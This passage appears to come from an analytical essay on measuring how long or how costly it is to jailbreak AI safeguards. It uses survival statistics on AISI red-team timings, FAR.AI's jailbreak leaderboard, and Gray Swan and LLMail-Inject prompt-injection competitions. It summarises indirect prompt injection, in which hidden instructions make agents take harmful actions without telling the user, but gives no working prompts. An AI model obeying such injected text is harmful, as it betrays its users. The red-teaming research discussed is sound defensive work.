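The measured time also excludes the team's preparation. Davies says that his team had been doing this work for two years and spends much of its time looking for new attacks. He adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. If the team became twice as fast between two tests, a safeguard that was twice as strong would appear not to have improved. AISI could check for this by keeping an old system unchanged and timing new recruits on it, with and without the team's latest tools. Experienced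 members couldn't usefully repeat the test because they would remember what worked.

### Why the measure is still useful

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. But it has a large advantage over the discovery times from bounty programmes. As of December 2025, AISI had broken every system it had tested, so if the team always continued until it succeeded, its records contain no censored attempts and even a simple average would be meaningful.

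The public can't calculate that average, because AISI has released only a few of its test times, chosen to illustrate particular points. A full list, with the date, type of misuse, level of access and number of people for each test, would be much more informative than the 40-fold ratio. It would also need to include any future tests that run out of time before anyone finds a universal jailbreak.

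### Results for newer models

AISI's next published time is six hours, which its researchers took to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six hours describe an earlier version, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final one. If the hazard is constant, a single time of six hours is compatible with a mean anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours.

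The tests covered different domains and the team had gained experience in between, so comparing this result with the seven hours for biological misuse does not show that safeguards had stopped improving.

OpenAI describes several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them before launch. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, "often developed within hours". Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this information, so they would probably need longer. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

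"Within hours" is too vague to average, but repeated successes put an upper limit on the mean time to success. If the hazard is constant, one success within eight hours shows with 95% confidence only that the mean is below 156 hours. Four successes in four rounds, each within eight hours, would lower that limit to 12.5 hours, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or their exact times. The limit would also be approximate, because each round began with a partly repaired system and a team that knew it better.

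OpenAI's account of the GPT-6 Astra safeguards is less informative. It gives no AISI attack time and reports only that four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak. If those firms had worked 500 hours in total, the mean time to bypass would be above 167 hours with 95% confidence, but if they had worked 50 hours, the lower bound would be only 17 hours. The success rule was also stricter than before. For GPT-5.6, the private testers' first requirement was prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak also had to leave the model able to do the harmful task well, which OpenAI checked with a test of how well the model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections in response.

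Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. When the model's classifiers detect cyber use, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A tester timing a bypass of Fable 5 therefore has to check which model wrote a harmful answer before recording the time.

### Measuring the cost in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in money instead of expert hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations on four models, along with 500 that an experienced red teamer had specified by hand.

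The software tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If a combination worked on at least half of a domain's requests, the software tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost with random search |
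|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, the same calculation as exposure divided by successes but with dollars in place of hours. It implies that the random search had a budget of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Because the same combinations were tried on every model, the comparison is far more precise than one based on two attack times. Random combinations succeeded 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6. But many combinations share building blocks, so the true uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests.

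The costs cover only what the model providers charge for queries. They leave out the work of building the software and the time the expert red teamer spent choosing 500 combinations. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. At $100 an hour, three hours of the expert's time would cost more than finding a jailbreak for Gemini by random search. The costs therefore apply to someone who already has FAR.AI's software, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else they show only relative difficulty.

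Even for that attacker, the price depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, its cheapest. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations of each other. Calculated this way, the cyber price rises to $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. An attacker who skips the quick first trial would pay $954. The ranking of the models stays the same under these changes, but a single dollar figure should not be taken too literally.

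### What "held" means

FAR.AI's announcement says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held". Statistically, the costs of jailbreaking them are censored, because the search ended without finding a universal jailbreak. The biology costs are also censored for the two models that failed in other domains, which fits AISI's finding that biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. All 12 censored combinations of model and domain have the same limit of $14,200, so the results don't show which is the strongest.

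The $14,200 limit comes from the calculation used earlier for tests with no successes, which replaces the count of zero with 3. It is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they interpret it as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. If the average were $14,200 and the hazard constant, about 7% of attackers would succeed for under $1,000.

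Even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, many others could also exist that do. If 300,000 out of 100 million combinations (0.3%) were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all 5% of the time.

Grading errors could also hide some successes. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgments and found that the graders missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% needed. This could explain some of the biology results for Grok and Gemini. It is less likely to explain the results for the two strongest models, because humans checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no successful jailbreaks.

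FAR.AI's test differs most from human red teaming in the kind of attack it used. It deliberately excluded methods that adjust to the target's responses, which human experts do constantly. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations of known techniques in the cyber domain, yet AISI's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The two results are compatible because AISI had privileged access and OpenAI had worked on fixes for the reported jailbreaks before launch. But at $100 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time costs $800, so a price above $14,200 for a random search through known techniques is weak evidence of what a skilled person would need to spend.

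## Public competitions: who produces the successes

Tests by small expert teams yield only one or two times to success per system, too few to show how much attackers differ. Public competitions set hundreds of people against the same systems, and each person can succeed many times. An organiser could collect repeated times for each attacker, like those Proschan had for each aircraft, but most publish only totals and rankings.

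The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The organisers asked for separate filters and classifiers to be off, so the results describe the models alone, without the layers of safeguards used in the bounty programmes.

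### Measuring concentration

A Lorenz curve shows how unequally people contribute to a total. Its value L(p) is the share of the total that comes from the fraction p of people who contribute least. If everyone contributes equally, L(p) = p. The top-k share is the share from the k largest contributors, which for n people is 1 − L(1 − k/n).

In the Gray Swan competition, the top 50 people were 11% of participants and accounted for about 88% of attempts, of submissions sent for judging, and of successes.

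These shares depend on who counts as a participant. If another 464 people had each tried once and left, the top 50 would have been 5% of participants instead of 11%, but would still have made almost the same share of attempts. So a contest that attracts casual visitors will look more unequal than one that screens its applicants, even if the serious attackers are the same.

### Effort or skill

If the same 50 people led on every measure, the averages would be as follows.

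| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
| Submissions per person | 1,190 | 20 |
| Successes per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The top 50 made 61 times as many attempts per person as everyone else and had 61 times as many successes per person. On these figures, their lead came entirely from making more attempts. In the two-group example, by contrast, five specialists produced most of the bypasses in about 1% of the hours. A competition participant without a success isn't necessarily a weak attacker, because at a 3.2% success rate per attempt, someone who stops after 20 attempts has a 52% chance of having no successes.

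But Dziemian and colleagues draw a separate curve for each measure and don't say whether the same 50 people lead all three. In the most extreme case, one group of 50 could have made 88% of the attempts and another 50, with no members in common, could have had 88% of the successes. The second group would then have succeeded at least 54 times as often per attempt as the first. A gap that large is hard to believe, but the lists could easily differ by some names.

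Even if the lists match, the curves could hide real differences in skill. Suppose the number of attempts per person follows a log-normal distribution. For the top 11% to make 88% of the attempts, someone one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale must make 11 times as many attempts as the median person. Suppose success rates also vary, independently of effort, and someone one standard deviation above the median succeeds twice as often per attempt. The top 11% would then have 90% of the successes instead of 88%. If that person succeeded three times as often, the share would be 92%. Effort varies so much in this competition that a twofold difference in skill barely changes the curve, and "approximately 88%" is too imprecise to rule one out.

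A table with one anonymous row per person, giving attempts and successes, would settle most of this. A table with one row for each combination of person, model and scenario would be even better. Each row would give the number of attempts up to the first success or, if there was none, the total number of attempts. Analysts could then draw Kaplan-Meier curves and check whether the same people were fast in every scenario.

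An early project at Anthropic did estimate effort and skill separately. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. The researchers then used a model to estimate each person's effectiveness, after allowing for which AI system they attacked and how harmful their stated aim was. Some people were particularly effective, so skill varied as well as effort. The researchers measured effectiveness with an automated score for the most harmful reply, which can't be converted into a time to bypass. Most workers also earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some reused a template with a few words changed. Paying people this way inflates the number of attacks from the busiest workers.

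Concentration also makes the published success rates less certain than they look. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%). An interval that narrow treats every attempt as independent, although most attempts came from a few dozen people. If attempts in this setting were as concentrated as they were overall, they would provide no more information about attackers in general than attempts split equally among 64 people. If individual success rates also have a standard deviation as large as their mean, the interval widens to about 3.6% to 6.0%. This matters much less for comparing the most and least robust models, against which attacks succeeded 0.5% and 8.5% of the time.

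### Attacks that work more than once

For every model, total successes rose roughly in line with total attempts. This does not show that the attackers were alike, because the total rises steadily whenever the mix of people at work hardly changes. Differences between attackers lower the group hazard only if the fast ones leave after their first bypass, and in a competition they stay and keep scoring.

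For several models, the lines steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered an effective attack at that point and then reused it.

The researchers grouped nearly identical successful attacks and found five groups that each worked in at least three of the 41 scenarios. The group with the widest reach contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four people each supplied one entire group, and these four groups worked in the most scenarios. Nine people supplied the fifth. The four people may have been unusually skilled, or lucky, or among those who tried the most. Their groups contain 98 attacks, under 4% of those compared, so these attacks explain little of the overall concentration in successes.

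Reusable attacks also mean that two people with the same success rate per attempt can have very different times to bypass. Suppose one person finds a reusable attack after 500 attempts and gets another 19 successes from it in the next 100, while a second person finds a new attack every 30 attempts. After 600 attempts both have 20 successes, but the first person took 500 attempts to reach their first bypass and the second took 30.

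The order in which people attack the models affects how fast they appear, for a similar reason. Researchers replayed the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the collected attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Someone who beats Opus first and reuses the attack will therefore appear very fast on the other models, because the earlier attempts are counted under Opus.

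### Ceilings, prizes and copies

Gray Swan ran a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. A Gray Swan results page (2025) gives counts for the top ten participants. Five tied at 924 "unique breaks", and the other five had between 835 and 910.

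Five people tied at the top, almost certainly because they had run out of things to break. With 22 models and 44 target behaviours, there were at most 968 combinations, and two of the models joined late. The ten leaders had 8,955 unique breaks in total. If the overall total counts successes in the same way, 0.5% of participants produced about 14% of the successes. The limit on combinations hides how far ahead the leaders were, because someone who broke everything in a week has the same count as someone who needed the whole month. Gray Swan used speed to rank the five, but published only their order. Their times would have been more useful here than the counts.

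The prizes in this competition affected what people did. They rewarded the number of breaks, speed, being the first to break a particular combination, and newcomers' first successes. The person in fourth place won more in total ($9,262) than the person in first place ($7,332), so the overall ranking reflects only part of what participants were competing for. A prize for the number of successes encourages people to reuse an attack on as many targets as possible, which increases the leaders' share of successes. A prize for being first can cut other people's attempts short, as in bounty programmes that pay only one winner. A public leaderboard can also lead people to stop when they see that they can't catch up, but it shows which tasks are possible.

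Copying can make successes look either more or less concentrated among participants than discoveries are. Someone who reuses an attack 60 times gains a larger share of the successes without discovering anything new, while 60 people who copy one person's attack make the successes look evenly spread. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates used against the same model and scenario, but a copy with one word changed still counts as a separate attack.

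### Submissions before the first success

The best public data for separating effort from skill comes from the LLMail-Inject challenge, in which teams attacked a simulated email assistant. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions to 40 combinations of task, model and defence. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) counts how many submissions each successful team made to a combination before its first success.

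| Defence | Mean submissions before first success | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 4.8 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 | 3.3 |
| Language model acting as judge | 506 | 948 | 1.9 |

If all teams had the same constant hazard, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, and the contest's deadline would make it smaller. The much larger standard deviations show that a few first successes took far longer than the rest. Teams probably differed in skill, but the figures also mix easy tasks with hard ones. Teams that had already solved one combination could also reuse their attack on the next and succeed almost immediately.

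The averages also leave out every team that failed. On the most complex of the four tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 32% got past the judge, and 17% got past all the defences together. The judge's average therefore leaves out around two-thirds of the teams that tried, compared with two-fifths for the classifier. The true gap between the two defences is probably larger than the sixfold difference in the table.

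Abdelnabi and colleagues released every submission with a team number, a timestamp and the result, so other researchers can count the submissions of teams that never succeeded and draw a survival curve for each combination. They could also follow each team across the 40 combinations to see whether the fast teams were fast from the start or only after their first success.

Accounts from two of the leading entrants suggest different views of how much prior knowledge matters. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that a team from the security company Trend Micro solved 36 combinations and credited its early progress to previous work on detecting prompt injections, which isn't reflected in the team's submission count. Another winner, who solved 35, said the challenge was suitable for beginners because it doesn't require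 extensive knowledge.

### Who reaches the last task

In September 2025 the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training platform Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active participants finished the introductory task and 34% finished the last. The 98% is high partly because "active" meant having solved at least one task. Of everyone who registered, 42% finished the introductory task and 15% finished the last.

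Of the 143 active participants who didn't finish the last task, 96 started it and failed, so their attempts are censored. The other 47 never started it, so they provide no evidence about how long it takes. Leaving out those 47 raises the success rate from 34% to 44%, but the people who started were not a random sample, because the earlier tasks had filtered out some participants.

According to the published counts, all 123 participants who had solved the ten other tasks tried the last one, and 72 of them (59%) succeeded. Of the 94 other participants, 47 tried it and only two succeeded. If the 47 who never tried had succeeded at the same low rate, there would have been two more successes, and the overall rate would be 35%. The 44% success rate among those who tried therefore describes a selected group, and the 34% rate among all active participants is close to what we should expect if everyone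 had tried.

The gap between 59% and 4% is also good evidence of lasting differences between people, since luck alone would not make the same participants succeed on task after task. The gap doesn't show whether those differences are in skill or persistence, because the analysis measured effort by how many times participants launched a task, and the hours spent on each launch could vary widely.

Success rates from other contests with successive stages need the same care. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that 19% of players escaped the first of three virtual rooms and 4% escaped the second. The 4% is based only on the 108 players who entered the second room, four of whom escaped.

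### Time to the first solve

For the same contest, Bozdemir and colleagues measured the time from when each active participant first launched any task to their first solve, a distribution that is rarely available. The median was 19 minutes (0.32 hours). Measured from the start of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, over 40 times as long, mostly because people joined at different times.

The last column below shows what a constant hazard would predict if it matched the data after one hour.

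| Hours after first launch | Participants without a solve, out of 217 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 44 | 16 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 18 | under 0.1 |
| 24 | 11 | under 0.1 |

A constant hazard fits very badly. Between one hour and 24 hours, the number of participants still without a solve falls only about fivefold, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.5. Large differences between attackers would produce this pattern, but the tail could also be long because the clock kept running while people slept or went to work. The data also exclude anyone who launched a task and never solved one, which makes the tail look shorter than it was. Measuring active hours and including the unsuccessful participants would show how much of the tail remains.

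In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) calculated 12 measures of text complexity, such as length and variety of vocabulary, using more than two million chatbot conversations. They tested each measure on ordinary conversations, failed jailbreaks and successful ones, and none of the 36 distributions followed a power law. They interpret this as a sign of natural limits on how sophisticated jailbreaks become. The finding has little bearing on how long jailbreaks take to find, because a short, simple prompt may take an afternoon or several months to find.

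## Earlier evidence from computer security and timed expert work

Security researchers timed attacks on ordinary computer systems long before AI systems had safeguards. An experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden may have been the first. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) set out to measure security the way engineers measure reliability. In effect, they proposed estimating the survival function S(t), where t is the attacker's effort.

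### Students attacking a working system

The target was a network of 22 workstations and a file server that other people were using at the time. Twenty-two students came to the briefing, but only 13 reported an attack or a breach. Over seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

The organisers ran into many of the measurement problems that now affect AI bounty programmes. Students left out much of the time they spent thinking and planning, and they disagreed about what counted as a breach. Some stopped taking part once they had full control of the server. The organisers initially set no deadline because they thought people might behave differently as one approached, but they announced one after five weeks because there was so little activity. The nine students who reported nothing can't appear on a survival curve, because nobody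 knows how long they worked, if they worked at all.

Olovsson and colleagues had also hoped to combine time, skill and outside resources into a single measure of effort that would account for differences between attackers, but they found no way to do it. Even for the most common attack, the time varied a lot, partly because at least one student had to look up details that most of the others already knew. AISI avoids the problem by reporting hours and describing the attackers separately, but this still leaves no single measure that accounts for their differences.

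In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson used data from several experiments of this kind to suggest that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes the few that occur to luck. In the standard attack phase, the chance of success is considerably higher. It drops again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to come up with something new.

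Within the standard phase, the breaches looked statistically equivalent and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, which implies a constant hazard. This is plausible if each student had a stock of known methods with similar chances of working, because one failure would then reveal little about whether the next attempt would work. The students also had similar training, which keeps differences in hazard between them small.

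But pooled times between breaches can hide such differences. Suppose five attackers average 4 hours per breach, another five average 40, and all ten work for 40 hours. The fast group will produce about 50 breaches and the slow group about five, so about 91% of the recorded times will come from the fast group.

A constant hazard may therefore be a fair assumption when a red teamer still has plenty of known techniques to try and some of them work on the model. The assumption has less support for the strongest safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations of known techniques, so an attacker relying on those techniques would have had no productive standard phase and would have had to innovate. Jonsson and Olovsson's exponential result doesn't cover the innovative phase.

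### When the targets differ

Hannes Holm tested the exponential assumption on far more data in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), using intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential did, and a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, was the better fit for the time to the first intrusion.

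This is good evidence of a heavy tail, but not of a heavy tail in how long human attackers take. The intrusions were malware infections, so nobody was working steadily on one machine, and the times recorded were calendar time, not effort. Some computers presumably ran older software or had less careful users, and differences between targets can produce a heavy tail in the same mathematical way as differences between attackers. The closest AI equivalent is a record of how long it takes to get past safeguards across many different models or requests. A heavy tail in that record shouldn't be used to predict how long a slow red teamer will take on one system.

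Holm also found that successive infections of the same computer tended to come faster. Hidden differences between computers could produce this pattern even if an infection does not weaken a computer. If infection rates across computers follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, a computer with k infections in time t has an expected rate of (a + k)/(b + t). Each infection raises the expected rate because it is evidence that the computer was already vulnerable.

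The same reasoning applies to people. In the earlier population of attackers with a = 1 and b = 93, the median time to bypass is 93 hours. If one of them succeeds after 20 hours and starts looking for a second, unrelated bypass, the median for that search is 47 hours. The median is lower because this attacker is probably one of the faster ones, not because the attacker has improved or the safeguard has weakened.

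In studies of hacked websites, the exact time of a breach is often unknown. Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing Hacks*, knew only when each hacked site was last clean and when it appeared on a blacklist, which statisticians call interval censoring. If those times are t₁ and t₂, the site contributes S(t₁) − S(t₂) to the likelihood. A developer who finds bypasses through weekly log reviews has the same kind of data and could use the same formula. For example, with a constant hazard and a mean time to bypass of 56 hours, the probability of a bypass between the tenth and twentieth hours is 0.14.

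The data covered 49,347 blacklisted sites and 336,671 others with no known hack. Liu and colleagues gave each feature of a site's code, such as the version of its publishing software, its own contribution to the hazard, and let that contribution jump up or down over time. Their model predicted hacks on sites held out of the fitting much better than a Cox regression with fixed effects. (To make predictions from the Cox model they had to assume a baseline hazard, and they chose a uniform one, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

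The estimated hazards moved in jumps. A shorter paper on the same work, *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016), describes sites running one version of WordPress, a common publishing system. In early 2013 attackers hacked a few of them, apparently as a trial. After a few quiet weeks, a much larger campaign followed. A smooth curve fitted to the quiet weeks would have badly underestimated the hazard during that campaign.

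If someone published a working jailbreak for an AI safeguard, the hazard would likewise jump for every attacker on the same date, whether they had worked for one hour or 100. A survival curve plotted only against hours of effort would blur that jump, so organisers should also record calendar dates.

### An estimate without timed attackers

Where no attack times existed, engineers sometimes built an estimate from other quantities. At Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, wanted to know how much a set of security improvements had helped an industrial control system. Their model gives the expected time to compromise one component as

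T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P₁)u.

Here P₁ is the probability that the attacker already has a working exploit for one of the component's known flaws, and t₁ is the time needed to use it. Otherwise the attacker tries to find or write an exploit for a known flaw, which takes t₂ on average. With probability u, none of the known flaws is usable, and the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one, which takes t₃.

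The next table shows the assumptions about each skill level and the results for the weakest component, which had 19 known flaws before the improvements and 11 afterwards.

| Skill level | Ready exploits | Share of flaws usable | Days before | Days after | Days with no known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
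| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

Few of the inputs are measurements of attackers. McQueen and colleagues set t₁ to eight hours, "somewhat arbitrarily". They had compared a remark that preparing an attack takes a few days with Jonsson's finding that a pair of students needed about four hours. The 50 exploits for a novice come from a public website, and the higher numbers are assumptions. Two averages do come from data, the 5.8 days from a flaw's announcement to an exploit's release and the 30 days between discoveries of new flaws. But these describe the whole security community, not one person's effort.

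One expert estimated the shares of usable flaws by judging 20 examples, of which a novice could use three. Sampling error alone gives that 15% a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%, which means the formula's estimate of 193 days for a novice could range from about 71 to 940 days. McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated the estimates. A later revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

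The model's numbers don't apply to AI safeguards, but its structure is useful because it separates using a known attack, adapting one and finding a new one, which is the difference between AISI's 10-minute and seven-hour results. It also shows that an average can be far from any likely result. With 19 known flaws, an expert has a 60% chance of needing about one day and a 40% chance of needing about six, which gives the average of 2.9 days in the table. A similar model for a safeguard could be worth building if each of its times were measured on real red teamers.

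### Flaws that run out

Companies paid outsiders to find software flaws years before they paid for jailbreaks. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined in proportion to t^(−0.4), which leaves the weekly rate after a year at about a fifth of its first-week level. But Twitter's programme kept an almost constant rate, and the programme run by the social network VKontakte peaked months after it opened.

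Discoveries were also unevenly spread across researchers. In one programme, the number of rewarded finds per researcher had a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.63. If the whole distribution had that shape, the top 11% of finders would account for about 43% of the finds. In Gray Swan's competition on AI agents, the top 11% of participants had 88% of the successes. The rules probably explain part of the gap, because competitors could reuse one attack on many targets, whereas a software company normally fixes a flaw and pays for it once.

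Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher brings particular skills, soon exhausts what those skills can find in one programme, and does better by moving on. They advise organisers to recruit new people rather than try to keep those who have already done well. The number of finds in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with an exponent of 1.10. Programmes with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.1 times as many finds.

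But they had no data on hours worked, so nobody can tell whether finds declined because flaws became harder to find or because people stopped looking. Attention clearly mattered, because in their simplest regression each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a given month for every new programme that opened that month. An AI developer who sees fewer reports over time faces the same ambiguity and could resolve it by logging queries.

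Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, give a theoretical reason to expect a decline even if effort stays constant. They consider a large program in which testers fix each flaw once they find it. Suppose random testing finds a particular flaw at rate ε. The flaw is still there after time t with probability e^(−εt), so on average it contributes εe^(−εt) to the program's failure rate. Easy flaws contribute little because testers have probably fixed them by then, and very hard flaws because they rarely cause a failure. The contribution is largest for flaws with ε = 1/t, at about 0.37/t. A program that started with N flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.37N/t, however their difficulty is distributed.

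To get close to 1/t in practice, a program needs flaws of widely differing difficulty. If the number of flaws with rates near ε is proportional to 1/ε, there are equally many in each tenfold range of difficulty, and the total failure rate is

∫₀^∞ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t,

where k measures how densely the flaws are spread. With k = 4, the mean time to the next failure is 250 hours after 1,000 hours of testing and 2,500 hours after 10,000. Testers would find about nine more flaws in between, and each further tenfold improvement would take ten times as much testing. If instead the program had started with ten equally hard flaws, each taking 100 hours to find on average, the mean time to the next failure after 1,000 hours would be over 200,000 hours.

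The same mixture of exponentials makes a group of unequal attackers slow down, but here it comes from differences between the flaws, so it can arise even if the attackers are identical. Brady and colleagues argue that the failure rate of a large system will usually be close to k/t over a wide range of testing times t. They cite Adams's study of IBM mainframe operating systems, and the common view among safety engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to reach a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours.

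Adams's data don't match the simple rule everywhere. Among the easier flaws, the numbers were closer to ε^(−1.5), which implies an early decline of t^(−0.5). That exponent is close to the 0.4 from the bounty programmes, but this may be a coincidence, since Adams's data use testing time and the bounty data use calendar time. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the way people allocate their time makes the decline slower than 1/t.

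For AI safeguards, the 1/t argument applies only if the developer repairs what testers find, as OpenAI did between AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's public demonstration, where the classifiers stayed the same all week. The repair also has to remove the flaw, because the hazard will fall more slowly if a fix blocks one wording of a jailbreak and leaves others open. Where the argument holds, a developer can't expect a few hundred hours of testing and repair to produce a safeguard that lasts many thousands of hours.

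Brady and colleagues also warn that a team tests only the parts of a system it thinks to try, and that when the software passes to a new tester, "a number of important bugs are often found quite quickly". The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system are a similar case. These results are a good reason to have several teams test in parallel, and to treat one team's falling rate of discovery as evidence only about that team's methods.

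### When skilled people fail

The largest recent collection of timed expert work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measure an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs, which they estimated by timing professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The professionals made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

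Many of those attempts failed. In the revised version of the study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at very short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones, which take from a minute to 30 hours. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the successful times. A group of eight-hour research tasks has a fixed length, and researchers estimated the length of 21 other tasks. The 272 failures on longer tasks therefore have no direct effect on the estimated lengths.

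Averaging over successes alone is again an error, and it can be a large one. Suppose people's times on a task are log-normal with a median of eight hours, and someone one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale takes 2.7 times as long as the median. If everyone who hasn't finished gives up at eight hours, half succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 3.6 hours, less than half the true median. The real bias could be smaller or larger, because people stopped at different points and for different reasons. Kwa and colleagues note that their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early, which makes the censoring informative.

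There is a reasonable case for leaving failures out. METR wants to know how long a qualified person would take, and someone who fails because they lack the necessary knowledge provides little information about that. A wrong answer also differs from a censored attempt, since the person had stopped trying and might never have noticed the mistake. But dropping every failure treats people who ran out of time as if they were unqualified.

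The bias affects METR's trend much less than it affects any single horizon. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the horizon rose from two seconds to 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings, or one every 207 days. If the longest tasks took twice as long as recorded and the times for the shortest were correct, o3's horizon would double, but this would add only one doubling to the trend and shorten the doubling time to about 191 days.

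Times to bypass have no such protection. Two safeguards may differ by a factor of two or three, which is about the size of the bias, and far more than half of the people who attack a strong safeguard fail. The bias would also distort a comparison between human and automated attackers. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, while its AI results include failures because the horizon depends on the model's success rate. If a tester did the same with red teamers, the humans would look faster than they are. METR recorded how long each attempt lasted, so analysts could instead treat people who ran out of time as censored and fit a survival curve.

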